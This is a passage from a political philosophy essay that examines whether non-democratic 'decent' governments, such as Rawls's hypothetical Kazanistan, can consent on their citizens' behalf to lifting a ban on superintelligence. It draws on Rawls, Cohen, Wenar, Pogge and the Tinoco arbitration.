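The rulers weigh these views and decide to consent. They guarantee an income to any factory worker who loses a job, and they give the Christians seats on a board that will control police use of the system. They tell the farmers that engineers have tested the method and found it safe. To satisfy the fifth guideline, they must also show how the decision serves a decent Muslim people that respects its minorities, and a promise of wealth is not enough to show this. To satisfy the sixth, they publish the terms, including who will receive the profits and who will pay for any damage.

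The farmers are not satisfied and point out that the engineers tested only weaker systems. The government owes them a fuller reply on that point, so it explains why it believes the results will hold for stronger systems. The farmers still refuse, and the rulers sign. On a fair reading, the rulers have followed all six guidelines, although the bodies that refused represent 5.7 million of the country's ten million people.

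Now suppose the government had abolished the hill people's council beforehand. They would still be a group but would have no body, which breaks the third guideline. The rulers would have nobody to consult on their behalf, which breaks the first. Approval from every other group would not fix this. The government could give the hill people a few seats on the farmers' council, since Rawls requires only that some of a body's members come from the group. But then half a million hill people would share a council with 3.1 million farmers, and the farmers' refusal would hide their approval. Rawls does not say who decides which people count as a separate group, so a government that draws up the list can choose which groups it has to consult.

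Suppose instead that all seven councils exist, but the risk report puts the chance of losing control of the system at one in ten and the rulers classify it. The councils receive a reassuring summary. The first three guidelines still hold, because every group has a body and the rulers have consulted them all. The fourth fails when the farmers ask why the rulers overruled them, because officials cannot honestly justify the decision while concealing the most important fact about it. The sixth arguably fails too, since terms of cooperation that include a secret one-in-ten risk are hardly explicit.

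Rawls's guidelines don't entitle the consulted bodies to the information the rulers have. Keeping that information secret would not violate his list of human rights either, since the list omits the right to seek and receive information. If nobody outside the government knew the report existed, nobody could complain that the guideline had failed.

In a third variation the report is public, the farmers refuse, and a minister answers, "You do not understand." The fourth guideline fails again, because the minister has justified nothing. Rawls would say that the country now has a paternalistic regime instead of a decent consultation hierarchy, even if the farmers had misunderstood the report and even if lifting the ban was wise. The minister was free to tell them they were wrong about the tests and show them the results, so that they could examine the evidence and reply. Officials will often be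 tempted to skip that step on a subject this technical, because explaining takes a long time and many of the objections will be mistaken.

### How much a refusal weighs

The seven answers from Kazanistan can support opposite conclusions, depending on how they are counted. Four bodies agreed to lift the ban and three refused, but the three that refused represent 5.7 million people and the four that agreed represent 4.3 million. A majority of individuals could still favour lifting the ban. If 40 per cent of the people in the refusing groups and 80 per cent of those in the agreeing groups support lifting it, then 5.72 million people are in favour and 4.28 million are against.

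Rawls asks the rulers to weigh the seven answers, not to count them in any of these ways. They can therefore give more weight to a small group with a lot to lose than to a large one with little at stake. But he doesn't say how much weight each answer should get, so the rulers could defend either decision from the same answers.

Rawls never mentions a veto, and his account leaves little room for one. He leaves the final decision to the rulers, and a body that could block it would share that power. If all seven bodies had a veto, half a million hill people could stop something that the other 9.5 million wanted. But he also promises the members of a decent society a substantial political role, and a group that the rulers can overrule every time, on every subject, hardly has one.

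Huseby (2018), in *In or Out?*, defends the value of consultation without a veto. He accepts that it falls far short of democratic participation but argues that the opportunity to express dissent is crucial for long-term reform. This is a good reason to prefer Kazanistan to a benevolent absolutism, and it also suggests a way to examine a real government, which is to check whether a consulted body has ever changed one of its decisions. If none has, an observer should doubt that the next consultation "may influence the outcome".

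A refusal has more force when a group can turn it into a legal argument, as in the women's rights reforms that Kazanistan's judges supported. The farmers could likewise argue that a fair idea of the common good does not allow the rulers to gamble with everybody's lives. But Rawls does not say how independent the judges are or whether they can overturn the rulers' decisions. The Christians would face a further difficulty, since all the senior judges belong to the majority religion.

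The closest thing to a veto in Rawls's account concerns human rights. In his discussion of oppressed groups on page 75, he writes that the consultation procedure "must be arranged to stop all such violations". If the farmers could show that lifting the ban would violate the right to life, the rulers would have to keep it, however many other bodies agreed to lift it. But Rawls was writing about abuses people had already suffered. He does not say how much risk of death a government may impose on its people before it violates their right to life.

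## From standing to consent on citizens' behalf

In the invented case, Kazanistan's rulers followed Rawls's six guidelines and then agreed to lift the ban on superintelligence, although the bodies that refused represented 5.7 million of its ten million people. If Kazanistan is as decent as Rawls imagined, other peoples must respect it as an equal. A farmer whose council refused can accept that and still insist that nobody consented on her behalf.

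To answer her, the rulers must also show that she has a duty to obey them, that their authority extends to exposing her to a grave danger, and that their acceptance of that danger counts as hers. None of these claims follows from the respect that foreigners owe Kazanistan, and neither the second nor the third follows from the one before it.

The philosopher Catherine Audard objects that Rawls separates how peoples treat each other from how they treat their own members. She notes that most thinkers see the two as deeply connected, and she thinks that separating them made him too tolerant of societies that limit human rights. Neither view helps Kazanistan's rulers. If Rawls is right, a theory of how peoples should treat each other cannot show what the rulers may do to the farmer, and if Audard is right, the farmer's complaint is also a reason for foreigners to respect Kazanistan less.

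### Three missing premises

Outsiders often have reasons to leave a government alone that do not depend on whether its subjects have a duty to obey it. An invasion might kill more people than the government would, or the invaders might rule worse. Similarly, the police may have no right to break into a flat where a couple is quarrelling about money, but that does not mean the wife must do as her husband tells her.

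The philosopher Joshua Cohen (2006), in *Is there a Human Right to Democracy?*, argues in the opposite direction. He starts from the widely shared view that people can have a duty to obey laws that are not fully just. If a society's members have such a duty, he argues, outsiders must not use force to change the arrangements those members are obliged to follow. But even if outsiders must not use force, it does not follow that the members have a duty to obey.

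Rawls closes this part of the gap by definition. He requires a decent society's law to place genuine moral duties on everyone in the territory, so if Kazanistan is truly decent, the farmer must obey its law. But the rulers have to show that she has this duty before they can call their society decent, so they cannot infer it from the respect that decency earns them. Rawls's criterion also concerns what members owe under the law, not what rulers may do to members. If Kazanistan passes a law to protect the laboratory, the farmer may have a genuine duty not to cut its power cable, even if she never agrees to what goes on inside.

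Some critics would not grant the rulers even this much. Nili (2011), in *Conceptualizing the curse*, holds that citizens have no duty to obey a government that lacks a democratic procedure. He accepts the consequence that Swiss women, until the 1970s, had no moral obligation to recognise governments they could not elect. That is hard to believe about a speed limit, which protects people whoever voted for it, but easier to believe about conscription. Perhaps a government needs stronger grounds the more it demands of people. If so, the farmer's duty to obey Kazanistan's traffic laws is poor evidence that its rulers can consent to superintelligence on the farmer's behalf.

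The rulers therefore need the premise that their authority includes accepting grave dangers for everyone. Most people think governments have some such power, since governments draft soldiers, build dams above towns and keep nuclear weapons. But a country that drafts soldiers to defend itself is responding to a danger that somebody else created, whereas Kazanistan's rulers would be helping to create one while a ban still protected their people from it. They could appeal to national defence only if another country was about to break the ban, and they would then have to make that case to the farmers.

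A government does not obtain its citizens' consent to a danger by imposing it, even if it has the right to impose it. A health officer can be fully justified in quarantining a traveller who objects, but the traveller has still not consented. The rulers' agreement counts as the farmer's only if they are also her agents, with authority to act in her name.

In *Is there a human right to democracy?*, a doctoral thesis that Cohen supervised, Abdul-Matin (2006) holds that a group can act responsibly as a group if it meets four conditions: it can form collective intentions, its culture leads members to act on them, it has agents with authority to act for it, and it has an effective practice of public accountability. Abdul-Matin argues that a people in Rawls's sense meets all four and need not be a democracy.

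This makes sense of the idea that Kazanistan, as a body, agreed to lift the ban. It is less clear that each member did. When a company's directors sign a lease, the company has agreed to pay the rent but its cleaners have not, which is fair because the company pays. But a superintelligence that escaped control could kill the farmer herself, so she has good reason to want the authorisation to come from her as well as from the body she belongs to.

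### Whoever controls the country

International law has an older rule that does not depend on any of the three premises. Whoever effectively controls a state can generally bind it, however they came to power. The classic statement of this rule is *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923), William Howard Taft's award as sole arbitrator between Britain and Costa Rica.

In January 1917 Costa Rica's secretary of war, Federico Tinoco, used the army to overthrow the president. He then held an election, which he won by about 61,000 votes to 259, and introduced a new constitution. Twenty states recognised his government, but the United States, Britain, France and Italy refused. By the summer of 1919 the country had turned against him, and he left for Europe. The new government annulled his government's contracts. Britain objected on behalf of two companies. The Royal Bank of Canada held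 998,000 colones in notes that Tinoco's government had issued, and an oil company had the right to explore four of the country's eight provinces.

Costa Rica argued that a usurper who had violated the constitution could not bind the nation. Taft disagreed, holding that a revolution naturally breaks the old constitution and that what mattered was whether Tinoco had really governed the country, with no rival government in it. Tinoco had done so for more than two years. Taft gave little weight to the American refusal to recognise Tinoco, because the Americans objected to how he took power and did not deny that he had it. Taft relied on several legal writers, including Edwin Borchard, who wrote that such a government's loans, contracts and, in general, its treaties bind the state, and that the government may even give away national territory.

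Taft nevertheless rejected most of what Britain wanted. He found that the bank had paid $200,000 to Tinoco and his brother as they prepared to leave the country, and must have known that the money was for their personal use. The bank received only a mortgage on the brother's estate, for half that sum. Taft also held the oil contract invalid because it promised the company protection from future taxes, and Tinoco's own constitution reserved tax decisions for both chambers of its congress sitting together. Only one chamber had approved the contract. Even a ruler in effective control could not bind Costa Rica for his private benefit or in breach of his own constitution.

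The rule is useful because foreigners need somebody to deal with, and people who live under a dictator still need imported medicine and peace treaties. It would also suit a ban on superintelligence. If a dictator promises not to build it, other countries want that promise to hold after he falls, and his subjects lose less from the promise than they might if he allowed it to be built.

But Taft was deciding what foreigners could claim from a state, not what its citizens had agreed to. He treated Costa Ricans' acquiescence in Tinoco's rule as evidence that Tinoco was in control. Costa Rica's lawyers replied that nobody could have removed Tinoco by ballot or unarmed protest, or organised an armed force against him inside the country. Taft answered that the causes of Tinoco's peaceful rule were not important. Judging whether Costa Ricans had consented, however, would depend heavily on those causes.

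### Pogge's two privileges

Thomas Pogge, who criticised Rawls for representing peoples instead of individuals, has long attacked the rule of effective control. As Nili quotes him, any group that holds effective power over a territory is recognised as entitled "to act on behalf of its people", however violently it took power and however badly it governs. The group can sell the country's natural resources, which Pogge calls the resource privilege, and borrow money in the people's name, which he calls the borrowing privilege. The people may have to repay the loans long after the group has gone.

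Pogge compares a coup to a warehouse robbery. Thieves who overpower the guards can sell the goods, but the buyer does not become the owner. But when a gang overpowers an elected government and sells the country's oil, courts around the world treat the buyer as the owner. Pogge's deeper objection is that the right to sell and borrow makes power worth fighting for, and whoever wins it can buy weapons and supporters with the proceeds. If control of a country also brought the right to license superintelligence there, people would have much more reason to fight for it.

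*Natural Resources and Government Responsiveness* (Wiens 2013) describes Pogge's remedy, in which a new democracy that depends on resource exports would declare in its constitution that sales by any future authoritarian ruler are void. An international panel of independent jurists would judge whether a government held power constitutionally, and buyers would then have reason to avoid buying from usurpers. A country could likewise declare void any such ruler's contracts to build superintelligence. This might deter foreign companies from building it there under a dictator, but it would do little good after they had finished, since a later government can refuse to honour a contract more easily than it can undo a system already running.

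Wiens doubts that changing the rules about sales would be enough. Governments respond to citizens partly because citizens can withhold taxes, votes or military service, and a ruler with oil money can ignore such threats. Norway and Canada escaped the problem because they had accountable institutions before they discovered huge oil reserves. Similarly, Kazanistan's rulers have a practical reason to listen to the farmers they consult while the state needs the farmers' taxes and their sons in the army. They would have less reason if superintelligence supplied the revenue and the soldiers.

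### Powers that come separately

The philosopher Allen Buchanan separates the recognition of a state from the legitimacy of its rule. Recognising a state means accepting that it has a state's powers and protections, such as the power to make treaties. Its rule is legitimate if those who govern are morally justified in making and enforcing laws, which Buchanan distinguishes from being owed obedience. On this view, other governments might accept Kazanistan's signature on a treaty even though its citizens had good grounds to deny that their rulers were entitled to give it. Nili notes that Buchanan makes democracy a condition of legitimacy wherever democracy is possible.

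Buchanan is also wary of demanding consent. *Popular sovereignty over natural resources* (Gümplová, 2018) cites his argument that no existing state has the consent of most of its citizens, and that politics is about how people can get along without it. This is a serious challenge to anyone who denies Kazanistan the power to consent but grants it to France. The argument is strongest for ordinary government, because people need roads and courts whether or not everyone agrees. Nobody needs a country to lift a ban on superintelligence in the same way, so its government could wait until it had something closer to consent.

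In an earlier article, *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, Buchanan (2000) accused Rawls of writing rules for a "vanished Westphalian world", the old order of independent states in which a ruler's treatment of his subjects was his own affair. He argued that the parties to Rawls's international agreement would choose quite different principles if they took account of the global institutions that now affect justice everywhere.

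The philosopher Leif Wenar (2008), in *Property Rights and the Resource Curse*, also thinks that world has vanished. He argues that since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, rulers can no longer defend whatever they do by pointing out that they are in charge. Sovereignty "no longer comes all in a piece", so a government might be entitled to issue money, keep order and defend the territory without being entitled to sell the country's oil. It has to justify the power to sell oil separately.

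These powers may depend on one another in the case of oil, because a government that cannot sell it may be unable to pay the police. But governments can pay the police without superintelligence. Wenar also writes that violence gives a regime no more authority over citizens' resources than over their persons. He was not thinking of AI, but his comparison supports extending the argument to it. If a government needs its people's authorisation to sell their oil, it should need at least as much authorisation to risk their lives.

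### Cohen's three conditions

Cohen and Wenar each propose a test that a government without elections could pass. Cohen's is a test of what he calls collective self-determination, which he thinks a society can have without being a democracy. It has three conditions:

1. Binding decisions come from a political process that represents the diverse interests and opinions of the people who must obey them, and the decisions are accountable to that process.
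2. Everyone has the right to dissent from these decisions and to appeal against them.
3. The government normally explains its decisions in public, and its explanations rest on a conception of the common good of the whole society.

The process may represent people by region, occupation or community of birth, and may give some groups extra weight. The society may have an official religion whose followers hold all the offices, and no competitive elections. Kazanistan could therefore pass. Cohen still believes that justice requires democracy everywhere, but he denies that democracy is a human right, so he considers an undemocratic society that passes unjust but not open to reproach from outsiders.

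Cohen's conditions improve on Rawls's by giving everyone the right of appeal, whereas Rawls has people object mainly through their groups. A farmer whose council had approved lifting the ban could still challenge the decision herself. Cohen does not say who would hear the appeal or whether they could reverse the decision, and an appeal to the minister who made the decision would be worth little. The word "normally" is another weakness, because rulers who wanted to hide a frightening risk report would claim that the case was exceptional.

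Cohen thinks these conditions matter because of their connection to membership. A government treats people as members when it gives their good due consideration, both in how it makes decisions and in what it decides, and people whom it simply dismisses are outsiders in their own country. Laws that show concern for people's good can place real obligations on them. This explains the farmer's duty to obey more convincingly than anything in Rawls's criterion, and the explanation is stronger if the society also provides decent health care, education and economic security, which Cohen regards as the best answer to the charge that one group is dominating the rest. But a government can give someone's good due consideration and still overrule her every time. Cohen offers his conditions as a test of self-determination and does not claim that people who lose under them have consented.

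### Wenar's conditions for a sale

Wenar's test is closer to what is needed because he designed it to check whether a people could have authorised something. He writes about the "resource curse", the tendency of poor countries with valuable minerals to suffer dictatorship, civil war and slow growth. His main example is Equatorial Guinea, where President Teodoro Obiang sold most of the oil to American companies. *Forbes* estimated Obiang's fortune at $600 million, while most of the country's people lived on less than what a dollar a day would buy in the United States.

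Wenar does not rest his case on the inequality. He starts from Article 1 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on those rights, which allows all peoples to dispose freely of their natural wealth. If the oil belongs to the people, Obiang can sell it only with some authorisation from them, just as a thief cannot pass on ownership of a stolen watch. A dictator will usually claim that his people agreed by staying silent. Wenar replies that silence can count as agreement only if the owners:

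- can find out about the sale;
- can stop it without severe costs to themselves;
- are not subject to extreme manipulation by the seller.

Wenar illustrates the condition about the consequences of dissent with an example from the philosopher A. John Simmons. A chairman asks any board member who objects to his proposal to signal it by chopping off an arm. When nobody does, their silence does not count as consent. He uses North Korea to illustrate manipulation, because the state dominates its people so completely that they could not give even tacit agreement to a sale of their oil.

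Wenar interprets these conditions generously, so that a government which fails them has no excuse. The press must have minimal freedom. Citizens must be able to learn which resources the government is selling, for how much, and who gets the money. They must be able to protest peacefully without fear of prison, torture or death. The government must also give them an effective way to express their unhappiness. Wenar accepts an unelected legislature that only advises the rulers, or even just occasions when people can hand in petitions, so Kazanistan's assemblies would be more than enough.

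Wenar requires that the owners be able to stop the sale, but an advisory legislature can only object to it, and he does not resolve this problem. In Kazanistan the farmers safely objected twice, and the rulers signed anyway. If people must be able to stop a decision, Rawls's consultation fails the test because the rulers keep the final say. If it is enough that people can complain safely, Kazanistan passes, but the test no longer shows that the owners could have prevented anything.

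Wenar's use of commercial law gives other countries some responsibility too. A buyer who has reason to suspect that goods are stolen does not become their owner. Wenar contrasts an executive who buys a Rolex at a department store with one who buys it from an unshaven man with several watches inside his coat. If Kazanistan's rulers classified the risk report, and foreign governments knew this when they accepted Kazanistan's agreement to lift the ban, those governments would be in much the same position as the second executive.

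Wenar also considers whether a government can act in its people's interests without asking them. He argues that sellers ordinarily cannot justify selling someone's property by showing that the owner benefited. The possible exception is an owner who is incompetent to decide. A government relying on this exception could not itself be responsible for the people's incompetence, and it would have to meet the strictest duties that the law places on any agent. Officials may well be tempted to argue that superintelligence is too technical for the public. By Wenar's reasoning, they could not do so if they had kept the public ignorant, and Rawls would call the argument paternalistic. Nili allows a similar exception for someone who spends an unconscious spouse's savings on lifesaving treatment for the spouse. A government might say that superintelligence will cure diseases, but this exception would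 not apply because its citizens are conscious and can answer for themselves.

### Making the test measurable

Courts could not easily investigate press freedom in every country that exports oil, so Wenar turned to the annual survey of political rights and civil liberties published by Freedom House, an American non-profit. The US government was already using the survey to decide which countries should receive certain development aid. In 2008 the survey rated each country from 1 (best) to 7 (worst) on both subjects. Wenar proposed that a 7 on either should be conclusive evidence that the people could not have authorised any sale. By this standard, international corporations were bringing more than 600 million barrels of illegitimately sold oil into the United States each year, or 12.7 per cent of US oil imports.

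Freedom House's descriptions of its political rights ratings distinguish rulers who consult their subjects from those who do not. A 7 meant that political rights were virtually nonexistent. Countries rated 6 included a few traditional monarchies that partly made up for their lack of political rights by consulting their subjects, tolerating political discussion and accepting petitions. Those monarchies would pass a test of whether rulers consult their subjects.

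Some much harsher governments would also pass Wenar's cut-off. Iran had a 6 on both Freedom House scales in 2008, and Freedom House wrote that countries with a 6 for civil liberties almost always had political prisoners. That conflicts with Wenar's own condition that people can protest without fear of prison. He chose the cut-off to catch only indisputable cases, so a rating of 7 is good evidence that a people did not consent, but a 6 is no evidence that it did.

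Freedom House's headline figure is now a score out of 100, with up to four points for each of 25 questions, ten about political rights and fifteen about civil liberties. Anyone applying Wenar's cut-off has to convert these points into the old ratings. A government can also gain points for things that have little to do with a particular decision. A fairly free country that classified its only report on superintelligence would score well, though its citizens could not find out what their government was agreeing to.

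Wenar's later book *Blood Oil* (2016) centers on popular resource sovereignty, the people's right to control their country's resources. According to Gümplová, civil and political rights become the main conditions for exercising this sovereignty legitimately. In 2008, Wenar had presented such rights as what his three conditions require in practice.

The three tests compare as follows.

| | What the test is for | How people are heard | What the rulers must tell them | Whether people can stop the decision |
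|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Whether other peoples owe the society equal respect | Through a body for each group | Reasons for the decision, and replies to objections | No |
| Cohen | Whether the society governs itself collectively | Through a process that represents diverse interests, with dissent and appeal open to all | Normally, a public explanation based on the common good | Only if an appeal can succeed |
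| Wenar | Whether the people could have authorised a sale | Through an advisory legislature or petitions, and peaceful protest | What is for sale, at what price, and who gets the money | Yes in principle, but an advisory body is enough in practice |

### Could have stopped it, or agreed to it

Several of Wenar's critics focus on the effects of his proposal. Cohen, whom Nili quotes, pointed out that a boycott based on the Freedom House cut-off might hit countries with little extreme poverty, such as Saudi Arabia and Cuba, and fast-growing ones such as China and Vietnam. It would leave alone India, Nigeria and Bangladesh, where many of the poorest people live. This is a good objection to a plan for reducing poverty, but not to the claim about consent, since people can be rich without having authorised their rulers. The test would matter for AI because China is on Cohen's list of countries that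 might fail it.

Gümplová objects to the framework itself. She argues that peoples' claims to resources do not always follow the borders of existing states, that these claims are not full and unlimited property rights, and that a government's legitimacy should depend on a broader range of human rights than civil and political ones. The point about borders applies with more force to superintelligence, because Kazanistan's oil lies within its borders, while a system that nobody could control would endanger people far outside them.

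Nili and Pogge argue that an opportunity to object cannot stand in for agreement. Nili imagines that Jane's spouse mortgages their house to pay for bets, then tells her that she could have found out, could easily have stopped it, and was never manipulated. Even if all of this is true, Jane did not agree. Pogge makes the same point about a stranger who sells your car. Nili adds that owners who appoint someone to act for them can dismiss that person when they like, as voters can with their representatives, and he concludes that a people can actually consent only through democratic elections.

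A defender of Wenar has a partial answer. Silence does sometimes amount to consent, as when a chairman asks whether anyone objects, everyone has heard him, and anyone can object freely. But the board members know that they have been asked and that their silence will be taken as a yes, and Jane did not. Rawls's consultation could supply that knowledge, since Kazanistan's rulers put the proposal to every group and waited for an answer. If all seven bodies had stayed silent or approved, the rulers would have had a respectable claim that the people agreed.

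But the farmers, the factory workers and the Christians refused. A government cannot claim tacit consent from people who have said no, so it needs a rule for deciding when the people as a whole has refused. Wenar requires only that citizens can influence decisions collectively if they choose to, and he does not say how many must object before the people, as owner of the oil, has rejected the sale. Without such a rule, a government can describe any number of objectors as a minority.

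## The case that only elected governments may consent

Nili thinks a people can consent only through elections, because only voters can dismiss those who act for them. Other defenders of democracy argue that a government does not ask its people as equals if it gives some of them a smaller voice than others. Some object that Rawls's international agreement gives a representative to each people but no representative to the dissenters within it. Others argue that only democracies reliably protect even his short list of human rights.

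Most of these writers were asking whether democracy is a human right, and so what outsiders may demand of a country. That is a different question from whether Kazanistan's rulers can agree to lift a ban on superintelligence in a farmer's name. An objection that fails against Rawls may therefore still succeed against the rulers' claim to consent for the farmer.

### Asking people as equals

The American philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from the premise that everyone's interests matter equally. As Peter (2015) explains in *A human right to democracy?*, Christiano adds that people's interests conflict, their judgement is biased, and they make mistakes, so they disagree about how to organise society. Each person therefore has an interest in correcting other people's biases, feeling at home in the society, and having others recognise them as an equal. Christiano concludes that "the only public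 way" to treat people as equals under these conditions is to give each person an equal say.

The word "public" is important. Suppose Kazanistan's rulers sincerely give the farmers' interests as much weight as the merchants'. The farmers have no way to check this, whereas anyone can check a vote count. Consultation also leaves the rulers' own biases in place. A minister who grew up among merchants may find their case for lifting the ban more sensible than the farmers' fears, and if the farmers complain that he is biased, he judges the complaint himself. If the farmers had equal votes, they could vote against his policy without first convincing him that he is biased.

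Peter, like David Estlund before her, asks why an equal say should lead to decisions that serve everyone's interests equally. Voters can neglect a minority as badly as a king can. She prefers a weaker right to political participation, based on legitimacy instead of justice. Her question is a serious challenge to anyone who defends democracy because of the decisions it produces. It matters less for consent, because people can consent to things that are bad for them, and a decision that benefits them may still not be theirs.

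Pablo Gilabert's *The Human Right to Democracy and the Pursuit of Global Justice* is also mainly about human rights, but it comes closer to the question of consent. Gilabert gives three reasons for favouring democracy. It respects people as agents who can make political judgements, gives rulers a strong incentive to look after those who live with their decisions, and helps citizens work out what they think, partly because they learn about politics by taking part. He accepts that a people can govern itself to some degree without democracy, but he sees a serious problem when rulers bypass their subjects' wills and then present their own will as the group's. Kazanistan's rulers would do this if they overruled three councils and announced that Kazanistan had agreed.

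The political philosopher Seyla Benhabib, in *Is There a Human Right to Democracy? Beyond Interventionism and Indifference* (2011), bases human rights on "communicative freedom", the capacity to say yes or no to a claim one understands, for reasons one accepts. She criticizes Rawls for passing over Article 21 of the Universal Declaration, which makes the will of the people the basis of a government's authority. By her standard, Kazanistan's rulers show the farmers only partial respect. They listen to the farmers' reasons and answer them, but the farmers' "no" has no effect unless the rulers allow it.

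### Cohen's reply

Joshua Cohen, who denies that democracy is a human right, accepts most of this. Cohen argues that people deserve equal respect because nearly everyone can understand fair terms of cooperation, see the reasons for them and follow them. Justice therefore requires equal rights to vote, hold office and speak, a strong presumption that all votes have equal weight, and an equal opportunity to influence politics. Someone who has this opportunity but never speaks up, or persuades nobody, has no complaint about having less influence than others. A society with fixed ranks does not respect people equally across ranks, even if it does so within each rank. Kazanistan would therefore be unjust by Cohen's standard even if its rulers followed all of Rawls's guidelines.

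He disagrees with the others about what all societies may demand of one another. He thinks human rights need a justification that people from different religious and philosophical traditions can reasonably accept. He believes that all persons are free and equal, but he does not think the truth of this claim is enough, because reasonable people can reject it. He describes Confucian and Islamic ways of thinking that give everyone rights as a member of society, tied to each person's duties, without treating all members as political equals. Human rights protect this membership, so a society can respect them without giving everyone a vote.

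Some readers will find this patronising, as though democracy were good for Westerners but too much to ask of anyone else. Cohen answers that in every country, justice requires democracy but human rights do not.

Cohen gives three arguments for setting the international standard lower than justice. The first is that outsiders may not forcibly change institutions that a society's own members have a duty to obey. The second is based on collective self-determination, which he thinks a society can have without elections. If such a society does not grossly harm its members' other basic interests, and democratic ideas have little influence in its culture, respect for its self-government is a reason not to demand democracy of it. The third is based on toleration. People usually identify with their society even when they criticise it, so contempt for the society is partly contempt for them.

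In *Critical Notice*, Kok-Chor Tan (2001) rejects the appeal to toleration, at least in the form Rawls gave it. A liberal state tolerates nonliberal religions and moral outlooks, but it does not tolerate alternatives to liberal politics, and Rawls calls doctrines that cannot support a democratic society unreasonable. Tan thinks liberals who tolerate Kazanistan's political system are inconsistent. Cohen could reply that he tolerates the system without endorsing it, since he openly calls it unjust. Their disagreement is about how liberals should treat Kazanistan, which is a different question from the one raised by the farmer who refused to lift the ban.

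The rulers cannot answer the farmer by appealing to toleration. Foreign governments may hold back criticism out of respect for Kazanistan's members, but she is one of those members, and respect for her gives nobody the authority to agree on her behalf. The argument about obedience does not help them either, because she can have a duty to obey a law she never agreed to. The rulers' position is even weaker on Cohen's own view of justice. He thinks they owe her an equal say, so they made the decision while denying her a right.

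People can give valid consent under unjust institutions, as a defender of the rulers might point out. An Englishwoman in 1900 could consent to an operation even though she could not vote in parliamentary elections. But she gave that consent herself. She would have needed a vote to agree to or refuse a decision made for the whole country, and Parliament had denied her one.

Cohen's argument from self-determination is more useful to the rulers. Perhaps most people in Kazanistan find it natural to speak through their groups and prefer to leave the final decision to the rulers. The rulers' signature might then count as the people's consent by the people's own standards.

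Gilabert raises three objections to rulers who defend their system by saying that the people accept it. First, nobody can be sure what people prefer if they cannot take a full part in politics and may be afraid to speak. Second, people who have never exercised political power have had little chance to form considered views about it. Third, if the people's opinion makes the system acceptable, it is hard to see why the rulers should refuse them a system in which their opinions decide what happens.

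Lever (2017), in *Towards a Political Philosophy of Human Rights*, thinks that critics such as Gilabert ask too much. She agrees that people should know about the alternatives and be free to discuss them. But she sees no reason why they must live in a democracy before anyone takes their opinion seriously, since democracies also have ignorance and poor debate. This is a good answer to the worry about inexperience. A farmer in Kazanistan can read about other countries, argue with her neighbours and sincerely conclude that she prefers consultation. But if most farmers have reached that conclusion, the rulers could let them confirm it in a free vote.

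Christiano allows that a people without democracy could govern itself. Peter quotes him as saying that people have a power to waive their right to democracy, because waiving it is also a way of controlling their political world. According to Lever, he requires universal consent for the waiver. One person in Kazanistan who insisted on her vote could then prevent it, so the power would be almost useless in practice. Even a unanimous waiver might not cover superintelligence, since agreeing to let rulers set taxes and run schools does not obviously include letting them make a decision that could kill their citizens.

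An unelected government has one other way to satisfy the argument from equality, which is to hold a free referendum on lifting the ban, with equal votes, and do what the voters decide. Lever points out that electing a distant legislature every few years is only one form of democracy, and that a say in running a workplace, a village or the local water supply may matter more to people's lives. If the argument from equality is sound, it rules out consent by every unelected government that decides for itself, however decent it is and however carefully it listens.

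### Who speaks for the dissenters

In Rawls's international agreement, Kazanistan's one representative is guided by the country's shared idea of the common good. Citizens who reject that idea have no representative of their own. Macedo, who defends Rawls, quotes two critics on this point. Allen Buchanan complains that Rawls "gives short shrift to dissenting individuals and minorities". Martha Nussbaum asks why a group that manages to form a state should have so much power over individuals, when a religious body within a country would have no such power.

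A made-up treaty shows why it matters who gets a representative. Suppose it lifts the ban on superintelligence and offers Kazanistan a large share of the profits, provided that the country lets foreign companies cover the hill people's valleys with data centres. The government would pay for the land and nobody would starve, so the treaty violates nothing on Rawls's short list of rights. A representative of Kazanistan as a whole has good reason to accept, since 9.5 million people gain and half a million lose their homes. But if each of the ten million people had a representative who did not know whom he or she represented, every representative would have a reason to demand better terms, because any of them might be speaking for one of the hill people.

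Tan finds this treatment of peoples hard to reconcile with Rawls's earlier work. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls refused to regard society as an organic whole "with a life of its own" superior to its members. Yet he rejects permanent transfers from rich countries to poor ones on the ground that a country should bear the consequences of its own bad policies. Tan objects that the citizens who bear them may have had no part in the policies, especially in a hierarchical society. He cites Charles Beitz's comparison of such citizens to children who suffer for their parents' poor choices. Tan and Beitz were writing about poverty, but the comparison also fits the farmers, who would live with the results of a decision that their own council opposed.

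Rawls's defenders can say that the international agreement was not meant to show that each member of a decent society had consented to its terms. Rawls instead protects dissenters through the consultation procedure and the right to emigrate.

Macedo makes respect for a society depend on these protections, but he warns outsiders not to assume that they know what its disadvantaged groups want. Women in traditional societies that are modernising often want more power without giving up their traditions, and many prefer compromise and gradual change. Given a fair chance to speak, they may not want foreigners to intervene. Still, he grants that it can be right to doubt whether changes are legitimate when women and men negotiate them from unequal positions.

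This is a good answer to a government that wants to impose sanctions on Kazanistan to help its women, but it does not entitle Kazanistan's men to speak for them. Macedo himself quotes the political scientist Jack Donnelly, who argues that if Asians really have the values that Asian autocrats attribute to them, the autocrats can safely trust them with the internationally recognised human rights. Similarly, rulers who are sure that their people want superintelligence should not be afraid to let them vote on it.

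Lever notes a troubling gap in Cohen's account of membership. Cohen never says explicitly that a decent hierarchical society must give women's lives and bodily safety the same importance as men's. Lever thinks he probably intends this, but asks whether people might reasonably regard a society as theirs even though their wellbeing counts for less than other people's. If so, a caste society could qualify. In a decision about superintelligence, rulers could then consult everyone but give some people's deaths less weight than others', and might accept a danger to the hill people that they would never accept for themselves.

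In Rawls's account, the right to leave is the closest thing to a personal refusal. It protects a Christian who cannot bear to live under an official religion, but it does much less for a farmer who fears superintelligence, because a system that nobody could control might reach the country she moved to.

A government could meet much of the objection about representation without holding national elections. It could send delegates from all seven councils to negotiate any treaty on superintelligence and refuse to sign unless every council agreed. No group would then have to accept terms that only the rulers had chosen. But a farmer who disagreed with her own council would still have nobody to speak for her. The obvious remedy is to count her separately, with a voice equal to everyone else's, but the objection then becomes Christiano's argument about equality. On its own, the objection about representation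 rules out only governments that leave some of their people unrepresented.

### What the record shows

Christiano has also defended democracy purely by its results. *An Instrumental Argument for a Human Right to Democracy* (2011, reprinted in part on the blog Habermas-Rawls, 2011) relies on the empirical claims that democracies normally protect certain very urgent and widely accepted human rights reliably, and that "nondemocracies and partial democracies reliably fail to protect these rights". If he is right, unelected governments fail Rawls's own conditions, and critics do not need to convince Rawls's followers that everyone deserves an equal vote. Rawls accepted this kind of test when he conceded that a bad enough record of oppression would settle the matter in favour of liberal democracy.

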